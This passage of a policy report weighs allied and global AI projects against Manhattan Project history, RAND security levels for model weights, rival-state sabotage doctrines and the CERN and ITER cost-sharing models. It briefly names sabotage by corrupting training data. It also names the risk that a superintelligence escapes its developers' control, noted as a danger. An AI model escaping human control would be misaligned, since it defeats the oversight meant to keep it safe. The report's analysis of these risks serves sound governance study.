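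A president who promised allies access to an AI project's models could face the same problem. A promise that Congress had debated and written into law would be safer, because a later Congress would have to repeal it openly. Congress might still repeal it, which is another reason for an ally to hand over its contribution in stages.

### Britain's own bomb

Britain decided in January 1947 to build a bomb without American help. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos on the effects of explosions, led the design work. His team tested a plutonium bomb off the coast of Australia on October 3, 1952. The American cut-off had slowed Britain but not stopped it, and Britain had spent scarce money repeating work its own scientists had already helped to do.

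Britain produced atomic bombs slowly and had only 14 in 1956. Under Project E, the United States began supplying bombs for British aircraft, but Americans kept custody of them. The Royal Air Force could plan to use these bombs, but it might not receive them in a crisis. A country that buys access to an AI model without holding the weights takes a similar risk.

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, which made American leaders more eager to pool scientific work with allies. In November Britain successfully tested a hydrogen bomb. Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act in 1958 so that the government could share weapon designs with allies that had already made "substantial progress" on their own, and the United States and Britain signed a mutual defence agreement on July 3.

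Britain thus regained American help after showing that it could build nuclear weapons alone. This supports the previous section's suggestion that middle powers should keep a team able to train its own models, even if those models are well behind the frontier. But building a bomb did not guarantee an ally American help. France tested one in 1960 and got no comparable agreement.

### Whether partners leak

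Conant had warned that sharing with the British would make secrets harder to keep. Wellerstein thinks Conant was "exactly correct", because the most important wartime atomic spy, Klaus Fuchs, came to Los Alamos with the British team. Fuchs was a German physicist who had fled the Nazis and become a British citizen. British security officers had cleared him, and the Americans accepted their word. He gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

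Other Soviet spies also came through the allies. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist at the Montreal laboratory, passed samples of uranium to Soviet agents. Canada learned of it from a Soviet defector, and British police arrested him in March 1946, while Congress was still debating the Atomic Energy Act. Donald Maclean, a British diplomat who was also a Soviet spy, became joint secretary in 1947 of the Combined Policy Committee, which was meant to give the allies a voice.

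Americans spied as well. Theodore Hall, a physicist from New York who was 18 when the project hired him, told the Soviets how the plutonium bomb worked. David Greenglass, an Army machinist, gave them rough sketches of parts for the explosive lenses. Historians identified Oscar Seborer, an American engineer at Los Alamos, as a spy only in 2019.

The British team had one known spy among about two dozen people, while the several thousand others at Los Alamos included at least three. The British rate was higher, but a single case is weak evidence of a rate. Without the British, Soviet scientists would have lost their best source and a way of checking the others, but they would still have had the basic idea from Hall. The bomb would also have lacked the British contributions, including those of Fuchs himself. Partners added to the leaks, but excluding them would not have kept the secret.

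What each spy could reveal depended more on his job than on his nationality. Groves wanted to compartmentalize Los Alamos so that people knew only what their own jobs required. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, persuaded him to let scientists discuss problems across groups, because the design depended on combining their ideas. Fuchs and Hall benefited from that openness. Greenglass, who worked in a machine shop, understood much less of what he saw.

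### Security levels for AI

AI developers face the same choice between open discussion and secrecy. The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) defines five security levels by the attackers each level should stop. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends these levels to the techniques and know-how behind the models. The table lists the attackers for each level and the compartments the newer report adds for research secrets.

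| Level | Attackers it should stop | Compartments for research secrets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | None |
| 2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Teams share sensitive work only with people who need it |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Named compartments with their own access lists and confidentiality agreements |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in most of their standard operations | Separate encryption keys for each compartment |
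| 5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations | Separate staff and suppliers for the most sensitive compartments |

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares the attacker at level 5 to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. RAND says only that a system at this level "could plausibly be claimed" to stop such attacks.

Weights are easier to protect than ideas because they are large files that a developer can keep in one place. Thiergart and colleagues would put them in "weight enclaves", isolated systems that run only approved code. A physical limit on the outgoing connection would keep anyone from copying the weights quickly, even if every other defence failed. Sending a two-terabyte file at one megabit per second would take about six months.

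Under this design, each enclave would have to sit in a single building, and staff would carry large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make it infeasible to spread a training run over several sites. The members of a joint project would probably have to train each model in one country, and a partner that wanted its own copy of the weights would need an equally secure building.

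A research secret can leak through a short conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a thief who learned a year's worth of methods could get almost three times as much from the same chips.

#### Clearances and foreign staff

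A government clearance allows someone to see secrets up to a certain level. Compartments restrict access further, to cleared people whose jobs require it. Thiergart and colleagues propose a private clearance system with five tiers. Everyone would fill in a long background questionnaire modelled on the American government's form. People in the third tier would report foreign contacts, and those in the fourth would also give notice of travel. Only people in the top tier could enter the most secure areas without an escort, and at least two of them would have to be there at all times.

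Companies can't check people as thoroughly as a government can, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough for level 5. Government vetting can also fail, as it did during the war when British officers cleared Fuchs and American officers cleared Hall. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that even world-class personnel security cannot rule out foreign agents.

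Level 5 conflicts directly with an allied project. In RAND's version for research secrets, only people cleared by a single country may see the most sensitive material, and the developer does not routinely share it with foreign governments or foreign staff. An American project that followed this rule would have to keep its allies' scientists away from its best methods. Belfield notes that government facilities, besides requiring citizenship, may reject people with close friends or family in hostile states, because those states could threaten them. An American company generally can't refuse to hire non-citizens on its own initiative, but it can if the government requires it.

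The project could protect its methods at level 5 and its weights at a lower level, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat as separate decisions. Allied staff could then test or run finished models without learning how to train them. But weights reveal some of the methods behind them, and allies would be kept out of training much as the British were kept out of Hanford. The members could instead create a joint clearance system. Belfield notes that the United States already shares highly sensitive intelligence with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. A joint system might meet RAND's standard, because RAND presents its measures as a benchmark rather than the only way to reach a level. But each member would have to trust the others' vetting, and Britain's vetting failed to identify Fuchs as a spy.

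#### The cost to research

Staff at many secure government sites work in cramped, windowless rooms and leave their phones outside. At level 5, RAND would also ban remote work on research secrets, restrict travel and possibly require people to live on site, as scientists did at Los Alamos. RAND would go further than Los Alamos by keeping people in the most sensitive compartments out of all the others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider this separation especially hard for AI, because researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas.

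The 20 experts consulted, a small group, largely accepted that strong security was necessary and that the strictest measures would be a heavy burden, but they disagreed about whether the security was worth that burden. Nobody has measured how much these rules would slow AI research. Suppose the compute needed for a given result took twelve months to halve instead of eight. The yearly gain from better algorithms would then fall from 2.8-fold to twofold. A project could lose its lead this way, which is a reason to apply the strictest rules only to the few secrets that matter most.

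#### Where developers stand

Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached level 3. Companies do not publish their levels, so their progress is hard to judge. In an undated talk called *Security*, Thiergart said that researchers still sometimes kept model weights on their laptops, which RAND's benchmark prohibits at level 2 and above. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that most frontier developers may already have many of the measures for the lowest levels and could start on level 3 now.

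Level 5 is still some way off. Thiergart and colleagues published only a preliminary draft in March 2026, with contributions from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. They want labs to have the option of reaching level 5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Buildings and chips have to come first because they take years to prepare. For example, the security features of Nvidia's Blackwell chips do not cover physical attacks.

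Most of this work points towards more government help. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what mattered most, and a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI came first. The paper also recommends that governments share classified warnings with labs and help vet staff. Some of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing, and they disclose that the company could profit from several of the recommendations. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach the top security level.

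### What survives the criticism of nuclear analogies

American officials often compare AI with the atomic bomb. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that such comparisons are leading to misguided policy. Gibbons says analysts have neglected three parts of the analogy: who commands the technology, how it is made safe, and the Manhattan Project label itself.

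She finds the comparison partly useful for thinking about command. An American president can order a nuclear attack alone, and the head of an AI company can decide alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. Both arrangements put too much responsibility on one person. But nuclear weapons have no equivalent of releasing a powerful, improvable tool to the public. A released model does its damage later, when other people misuse it, rather than directly as a nuclear weapon does.

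Gibbons's objection weakens any argument that AI needs a secret state project because the bomb had one. It weakens the British lesson about partners much less. Britain lost influence because its contribution was complete and Congress had never approved the promises made to it, and neither reason depends on an AI model resembling a bomb.

How much an ally would lose by being shut out depends on the technology. Britain could not buy an atomic bomb in 1946, but a country shut out of an AI project today could still buy access to commercial models or download open ones. On the other hand, an AI model falls behind within months, while the 1945 bomb design stayed useful for years.

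Two other recent criticisms are broader. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, argues that historical analogies tend to be comforting because people pick stories that ended tolerably well. That is a fair warning about the Anglo-American partnership, which lasted but could have ended in 1946. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. The British case supports starting at home, since Britain's agreement with the president had been in place for three years when Congress, unaware of it, made it unworkable.

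## How rival states would respond

When the United States stopped sharing atomic secrets, Britain built its own bomb. A hostile state facing an American AI project would have more options, because it would not be trying to stay on good terms with Washington. It could accept the American lead, compete, steal the project's work, sabotage the project, or bargain.

### The choices of a state that is behind

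A government that doesn't believe in the danger from superintelligence would find it easiest to accept an American lead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. A government that did so would see little reason to risk a war over it.

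A rival government that took the project seriously might race. China has far less AI compute than the United States, so it would start well behind. But in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released r1, a model that matched recent American ones such as OpenAI's o1 and cost much less to develop. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) concluded that the rational American response to such advances was to work with China.

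Stealing the project's research or model weights would cost a rival state less than racing to build its own model. It would also give that state a reason not to sabotage the project, since it couldn't copy a model that sabotage had ruined.

States have sabotaged rivals' nuclear programmes before. Barnett and Scher list Allied attacks on Germany's nuclear work in the Second World War, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's programme, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. North Korea still built a bomb. In each case the attackers were either at war with their target or much stronger than it, and neither is true of China and the United States.

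Belfield argues that a state that cannot win the race can only submit, reach an agreement, or threaten the leading state with measures such as sanctions, blockades, cyberattacks or strikes. It would probably combine threats with negotiation, because being able to damage the project gives it more to offer in return for limits on it.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to. They don't defend those reasons. They accept, for the sake of argument, two premises that supporters of a race need:

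1. The first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. For this to happen, its power would have to jump very quickly, or other states would keep up. It would also have to overcome its rivals' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.
2. Governments know this, act rationally and care most about survival. If China didn't know it, China would not be racing, and the United States would have nobody to beat.

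Katzke and Futerman infer three dangers from these premises. The first is war. A rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project succeeded, hoping to keep the fighting limited. The rival might not attack if it didn't understand what was at stake, but that contradicts the second premise. The United States could try to keep the project secret, but the construction, electricity use and movements of researchers would probably give it away. Or the rival might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody would have time for safety.

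The second danger is losing control of the AI. A system that could defeat any army could also defeat its maker, and a sudden jump in ability would leave little time to develop controls. The third danger is that the few people in charge of a controllable superintelligence could overpower every other institution in their own country, so an American victory might destroy the democracy that the project was supposed to defend.

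The level 5 security measures described in the previous section would protect the weights but might also increase the risk of war. Rival states may keep pace with the project if their spies can get into it, but if the spies are shut out, an attack may be the only way left to stop it.

#### Why they think restraint is possible

Katzke and Futerman think the AI race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. Many people instead describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Two states in a trust dilemma can avoid a race if each can check on the other, even imperfectly.

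Whether a state should hold back depends heavily on how much it would gain by racing alone, as a made-up example shows. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, a mutual race is worth 2, and a state that holds back while the other races gets 0. If racing alone is worth 5, a state should hold back when it sees more than a 29 percent chance that the other will. If racing alone is worth 9, the chance has to be above 67 percent. If it is worth more than 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and a state does better by racing even if it is certain the other will hold back.

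The argument depends on how much leaders value winning alone. Katzke and Futerman think the dangers of war, loss of control and concentrated power make it undesirable. The first two would threaten any leader, but concentrated power might not deter a leader who expected to hold it.

They also accept that a rational state might take a terrible risk. In their example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it goes ahead, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. But the example leaves out war and the damage to democracy. If those added more than 10 percentage points to the risk of going ahead, holding back would be safer. Holding back would also be safer if an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to below 10 percent.

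#### Objections

Aschenbrenner argued that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to work on safety and then negotiate from strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that he seems to assume the United States could get that far without a Chinese attack, and could then intimidate China or overthrow its government with acceptable losses. Aschenbrenner doesn't explain how the United States would do this.

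A stronger objection is that China might not attack. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that an attack would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

The first premise may also be false. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others. Discoveries would still need testing, and factories would still need time to make new products, so no country would suddenly be able to disarm the rest. This would remove the trap, but also most of the case for a crash project.

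The argument is weakest on verification. Katzke and Futerman say that inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI because the project would need the very largest data centres, but companies already build such data centres to train commercial models. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that detection would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less compute.

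### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage any rival that bids for dominance, and want governments to build a system of deterrence on this expectation. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers deter each other because each could still destroy the other after being attacked.

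They suggest that states agree on a ladder of increasingly serious actions, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war:

1. Spying on a developer's staff, messages and buildings.
2. Secret sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often, so that the finished model disappoints.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
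4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think states would rarely need to escalate to physical attacks. Training runs are unpredictable even when nobody interferes, so a developer might mistake the effects of a successful cyberattack for bad luck.

An American Manhattan Project for AI would be an obvious target, because satellites could see it and missiles could reach it. Building underground could take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore advise states against fortifying their data centres. They compare this to the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each remained vulnerable. They also recommend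 putting large data centres far from cities and using AI inspectors that protect a site's secrets by reporting only whether it is following the rules.

#### Whether a rival would notice in time

States can deter a rival's AI project only if they can detect it. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that Hendrycks and colleagues rely too much on chips and data centres as signs of progress. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, American spies might mistake this for a superintelligence project. They might also miss a better algorithm that needed few chips. Senior American officials said DeepSeek's breakthrough had surprised them.

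Arnold also thinks China can watch American laboratories more easily than the United States can watch Chinese ones, because American companies have weak security and China has fewer limits on domestic surveillance. This is a problem for MAIM because the side that saw less would have more reason to panic, and Barnett and Scher say that stability requires both sides to see enough and to be able to sabotage each other.

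Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that there would be time to act. They would make fully automated AI research the main red line, and they say most projections put superintelligence months or years after that. But they also say most frontier companies plan to automate their research, so the red line would prohibit something those companies already intend to do. Rivals would also have to agree on when AI assistance had become full automation.

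#### Whether sabotage would work

Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. This objection is strong while American AI development is spread over many companies and sites. It would be much weaker if a centralised project merged the companies and put its best researchers and chips in a few places, because American AI would then be easier to sabotage.

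*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) was an early evaluation of the scheme. Hendrycks and Khoja quote its objection that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives in to a threat or suffers an attack, so it may as well keep going and hope that the attack fails. They reply that the threat would still slow the project, because the state would have to spend money on defence instead of research and might choose less dangerous methods. That is a reasonable case for using sabotage to gain time, but it is a weaker claim than saying the threat would deter the state from continuing.

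#### Whether it would stay limited

Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first. Mazarr objects that MAIM instead depends on each side being ready to strike first on uncertain evidence. He and his RAND colleagues fear the result would be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Blocking the lower steps of the ladder could also make the higher ones more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, see deterrence as promising but warn that developers may learn to block cyberattacks and secret sabotage, which would leave states only missiles to threaten each other with.

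Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics are blaming MAIM for risks that come from superintelligence itself. They argue that states would have reasons to attack each other's projects with or without a doctrine, so it is better to discuss limits in advance. They are right about the temptation to attack, but Mazarr's alternative shows that governments could discuss limits without threatening to do so. He wants the United States and China to promise formally not to strike each other's AI programmes, and to make their societies and data centres harder to damage. Frelinger and Mueller, who also favour resilience, would add better defences against new AI-enabled weapons.

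Mazarr suggests hiding, hardening and dispersing data centres, but Hendrycks and colleagues would see these measures as signs of a bid for dominance. Hidden data centres would also be harder to inspect. Dispersal would be awkward for a centralised project, especially one that kept its weights in a single secure building.

### Whether allies would make a project less frightening

Belfield thinks a rival would fear an allied project less than an American one. A single leader could secretly decide to use advanced AI in a surprise attack, but could not easily persuade several governments and companies to go along without someone finding out. An allied project would also have to tell its members when a training run would start, how long it would last, and how much compute and what data it would use. The project could share some of this with rivals, along with edited safety assessments, without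 revealing how to build the model.

His argument works only if the allies can prevent a surprise. But the US government would probably make the final decisions and guard the data centres, so nothing physical would stop the president from using a model first and consulting the allies later. China would have more reason to feel reassured if the allies had a publicly known veto over military use. Roosevelt and Churchill kept Britain's veto over the atomic bomb secret, so it could not reassure rival states.

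China could also see an alliance that excludes it as encirclement. Belfield's list of members includes Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the Netherlands and other NATO countries. Together with the United States, they control nearly every step in making advanced chips. He counts their clear lead as an advantage, because the project could take its time over safety. But a clearer American lead would also make China more certain of losing, and China would then have to choose between submission, agreement and threats.

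Taiwan would be the most provocative member, because Beijing claims it as its own territory. Rendall and colleagues already expect an AI race to make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that Washington adds to that risk by viewing the competition as winner-takes-all. The project could buy Taiwanese chips without making Taiwan a member, though Taiwan would then get less for its cooperation.

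China probably cares less about which countries join the project than about what the project is for. Katzke and Futerman note that Amodei, for example, has called on democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority". An allied project with that aim would frighten China more than an American project limited to medicine and energy. Belfield's case is strongest when the two projects have the same aim and differ only in membership.

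### What China appears to want

China is not publicly known to have a centralised project to build superintelligence. Several companies compete there, as in the United States, and some publish their model weights. Rendall and colleagues see no obvious public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people connected with the United States have created and promoted almost all the talk of China racing to superintelligence. They also cite a 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to discuss superintelligence.

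China wants to lead in AI. Its government published a national development plan in 2017, and Arnold says that its top laboratories describe their work as part of a national effort to lead the world by 2030. But *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) argues that the US and Chinese governments mean different things by leadership. It says Washington looks at computing power, market value and test scores, while Beijing looks at how widely public services and industries use AI. Similarly, Mazarr summarises reports that Chinese experts expect a gradual competition with no decisive disadvantage for China, and think open models could win it influence around the world even if they are less capable.

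Much of this evidence is Western readings of Chinese opinion, and a government's public statements may differ from its plans. China could also change course quickly. Arnold notes that Chinese companies have to assist the government whenever it asks. Anthropic could take the Pentagon to court, but a Chinese company would find it much harder to resist a merger.

Chinese nuclear policy gives some idea of how Beijing might react to an American project. According to Katzke and Futerman, Chinese strategists want "asymmetric strategic stability", in which each side remains vulnerable to the other even though their forces are unequal. A superintelligence that could disarm China would leave only China vulnerable. China officially promises never to use nuclear weapons first, though its recent build-up has raised doubts. Even if it kept that promise, China could attack data centres with conventional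 weapons or cyberattacks.

If the United States races to build advanced AI, it could push China into becoming the rival it set out to beat. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race takes hold. They also point out that the United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell some powerful chips to China.

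### A global project

The most direct way to reassure China would be to let it join the project. A global project, perhaps under the United Nations, would leave no major power outside with a reason to attack it. It would also be more legitimate than a project limited to allies, because superintelligence would affect everyone. Turbov regards legitimacy as the UN's particular strength, but thinks no single institution has enough authority or ability to govern AI alone.

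Belfield considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable. He accepts that rivals have worked together on particle physics, fusion and the space station, but says that AI has far more military uses and that the risk of theft would be very high. A full member might not need to steal, since it would have a right to much of the research.

Members of an international project would also find it hard to agree on decisions. Belfield compares several voting systems and thinks each would risk either deadlock or outvoting the United States. In the UN Security Council, for example, both the United States and China can veto most important decisions. A veto would have little effect if the project continued during a deadlock. If the project had to stop, any great power could halt AI development, which is attractive on safety grounds but would tempt impatient members to leave and build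 their own AI.

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put the most dangerous nuclear work under an international authority, but the Soviet Union rejected it. Rendall and colleagues expect a global AI monopoly to meet some of the same obstacles, and Hendrycks and colleagues observe that policymakers have shown less interest in such a monopoly than in a Manhattan Project for AI.

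Smaller forms of cooperation look easier. Turbov analysed 1,041 policy documents from bodies including the UN, NATO and the African Union, and found that they were converging on similar priorities, such as accountability and data protection, despite using different methods. This suggests that countries could agree on some common rules. It is much weaker evidence that they could agree on who should hold a superintelligence, because they can share those priorities without settling that question.

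Rendall and colleagues think joint safety research could succeed even if larger plans fail, because no country wants a rival to lose control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a short version of the Manhattan Trap argument, recommends starting with talks between American and Chinese officials and technical experts. These talks could lead to an inspection agency like the one for nuclear energy. It would check what others were building without having to build anything itself.

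### Plan A

*AI 2040*, by Larsen, Dean and colleagues, goes much further. Its proposal, Plan A, would delay superintelligence until 2040 without a central project. It presents the plan as a detailed story in which the United States and China reach a deal in 2029. In the story, public research lets other countries see what developers are doing and enforce limits, so companies can advance slowly together instead of racing.

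Countries also deliberately enter what *AI 2040* calls "mutually assured compute destruction". This resembles MAIM, with chips at risk. The main difference is that the threat would come with an agreement and open research. Arnold's concern about missed breakthroughs would then matter less, because a rival could read about a new method instead of learning of it through spying. Rivals would also have little reason to steal research, since anyone could read it.

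Publishing everything has a serious drawback. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. Public research would speed this up for everyone who read it, including people in countries outside the deal. Plan A would therefore need tight control of chips, and even tighter control as methods improved. Publishing everything also conflicts with the security levels in the previous section, which treat research methods as secrets.

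A deal in 2029 could also come too late. Larsen and colleagues think companies will probably build AI that surpasses people within one to ten years. They are aware of this risk and want governments to adopt something like Plan A soon, since even in their own story it arrives "only in the nick of time".

They recommend the plan but don't expect governments to adopt it. They wrote it as a story because they think many policies sound workable until someone tries to describe, year by year, how they would succeed. That is a useful test, but the story assumes that Washington and Beijing will agree, which is the step the other proposals in this section struggle with. Katzke and Futerman would say that both governments should want to agree once they understand the danger. If Mazarr is right that progress will be gradual, the two governments may never face a moment alarming enough to make them sign.

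## What CERN, ITER, the space station and the F-35 show about sharing cost and work

If several governments built AI together, they would have to divide the cost and the work. Proposals for joint AI projects often use CERN, the ITER fusion reactor or the International Space Station as models. Belfield rejects all three in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* and prefers the F-35 fighter jet. He is right that the F-35 is closer to AI in military value, but a training run is harder to divide among countries than a jet. His $400 billion figure for the F-35's research and development is also wrong.

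### CERN

CERN runs particle accelerators on the border between Switzerland and France. Its members pay in cash, roughly in proportion to their national income. Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), a Council of member states sets the shares every three years, using average national income over the latest three years on record. The Council can cap any one state's share and reduce a poorer member's. A state that joins late also pays towards equipment the others have already bought, which lowers the other members' contributions. An AI project with that rule would have to decide how much its three-year-old chips were worth when a new member joined.

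Each CERN member has one vote, however much it pays, so Germany, which contributes about a fifth of the budget, has no more votes than Slovakia. A simple majority settles most questions, but the budget and the choice of director-general need a two-thirds majority, and admitting a new member needs unanimity. A state that owes more than two years' contributions normally loses its vote. Members can opt out of some programmes, but then they don't pay for them and generally can't vote on them.

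CERN must have "no concern with work for military requirements", and it has to publish its findings or make them generally available. The one exception is that a member may withhold its own information on security grounds.

CERN's largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, ran over budget and finished late, but not disastrously. The Council approved it in the mid-1990s at 2.6 billion Swiss francs, with completion due in 2005. A 2001 review found that the accelerator would cost about 480 million francs more, an 18 percent overrun. It started in September 2008, broke down nine days later and restarted in November 2009. CERN designed the accelerator centrally and bought most of it through its own contracts. National institutes built the detectors, mostly with their own money.

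CERN's largest funders give up little by accepting equal votes, because the other members can't use their votes to take anything valuable from them. Germany can read the results even if it loses every vote. The United States would give up far more if it paid for most of an AI project but had one vote in twenty on who received the model.

### ITER

ITER is a fusion reactor under construction in southern France. It is meant to show that fusing hydrogen nuclei, the process that powers the sun, can be a practical source of energy. Its seven members are the European Union (through its nuclear body, Euratom), China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States.

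Europe pays the most for ITER's construction. According to the *Final Accounts 2025* (2026) of Fusion for Energy, the EU agency that supplies Europe's share, France covers 9.09 percent as the host state, which is 20 percent of the European contribution. Europe's total is therefore about 45 percent. The other six members pay about 9 percent each, so France alone pays about as much as China or the United States.

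ITER's members signed the treaty in November 2006, and its text is attached to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006). The ITER Council must agree unanimously on the total budget, the cost shares, new members and the director-general. On most other matters it seeks consensus and, if that fails, holds a vote weighted by members' contributions. Europe, as host, must also agree to any decision about safety or licensing, and ITER must obey French safety law. Physics World reports that the French nuclear regulator briefly halted assembly in early 2022 over radiation shielding. A host state's regulator could stop a joint AI project in the same way, and that possibility would reassure some partners and alarm others.

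An ITER member that invents something while making its part of the reactor owns the invention. The member must license it to the other members free of charge for publicly funded fusion research, and for commercial fusion on terms at least as good as it offers anyone else. The central organisation owns what its own staff invent and licenses it to the members on similar terms. Companies keep more control over trade secrets they already had. ITER can use these to build, run and repair the reactor, but a member that wants them for its own research may have to pay.

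All of this is for peaceful purposes only, but the treaty does not require any member to transfer equipment or technology in breach of its own export controls. If an AI treaty had the same clause, Washington could use its export controls to withhold chips or model weights from its partners without breaching the treaty.

#### A machine made from national parts

ITER's members contribute mostly components rather than cash. Each has a national agency that hires companies, usually local ones, and sends the finished parts to France. The members agreed in advance what each part was worth, and a member earns credit for that value as its work passes inspection, whatever the real cost. If a magnet with an agreed value of €100 million costs €180 million to make, the member gets credit for €100 million and pays the other €80 million itself.

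This gives members a reason to control their costs, and it lets their industries learn from the work. But the central organisation can't move a part to a better supplier in another country unless the governments concerned agree. Politics also influenced who made what. Japan had wanted to host ITER, and a 2006 European Commission document lists Europe's concessions to it. Europe transferred work worth about 10 percent of construction costs to Japanese suppliers, promised to support a Japanese director-general and accepted more Japanese staff than Japan's contribution justified. As a result, Japan paid for about a tenth of the reactor and was given about a fifth of it to build.

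When organisations divide the work, their parts have to fit together. ITER has seven agencies and a central organisation, so 28 pairs might have to agree on something, and many of them share a component. The vacuum vessel, a ring-shaped steel chamber that will hold the hot fuel, consists of nine sectors, four from South Korea and five from Europe, which workers in France have to weld together. In 2022 ITER disclosed that the edges of some delivered sectors were the wrong shape for welding, and that cooling pipes on another component had cracked. It had to lift out and repair a module it had already installed. A single manufacturer could have made the same mistakes, but it could have changed the design and the production line together.

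#### Dates and costs

When the members signed the treaty, they expected the reactor to start in 2016. They have since revised the schedule several times. The table compares the two most recent plans. Its dates come from ITER (2024), except those for the end of the project, which come from the European Court of Auditors.

| Milestone | 2016 plan | 2024 plan |
|---|---|---|
| First operation | 2025 | 2034 |
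| Full magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 |
| Fusion with deuterium and tritium, the fuel planned for power plants | 2035 | 2039 |
| End of the project | 2042 | 2059 |

ITER points out that the 2025 start would have been a brief test with little scientific value, whereas in 2034 a more complete machine will begin more than two years of research. The latest delay sets back fusion with deuterium and tritium, the project's most important goal, by four years rather than nine. That is a fair correction, but the 2016 plan was already late. Research Professional News (2018) reported that ITER was 15 years behind schedule and that construction costs were 82 percent above the 2010 estimates.

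The cost is harder to establish, and after almost twenty years there is no agreed total. The European Court of Auditors reports that the EU agency's estimate for its own obligations rose from €21.2 billion at the end of 2023 to €25.8 billion a year later, mostly because of the new plan. Physics World reports that ITER's director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, said the delay would cost an extra €5 billion but declined to give a total for the project because contributions in kind make it so complicated to calculate. Europe's estimate would imply a total of about €57 billion if every member paid European prices, but not all do, so this is only a rough guide.

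The unanimity rule has left the new plan without formal approval. The Council endorsed it as a working plan in 2024 but did not settle the costs, and Fusion for Energy says the agencies are now carrying it out. The plan runs to 2059, but the treaty expires in 2042 and the Council can extend it by at most ten years, to 2052. To finish the plan, all seven members would have to ratify an amendment, and any of them could ask for something in return.

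ITER's structure has made the project slow and expensive but has not stopped it. By the end of July 2026, ITER had installed six of the nine reactor modules, the latest almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026).

#### Why Russia is still a member

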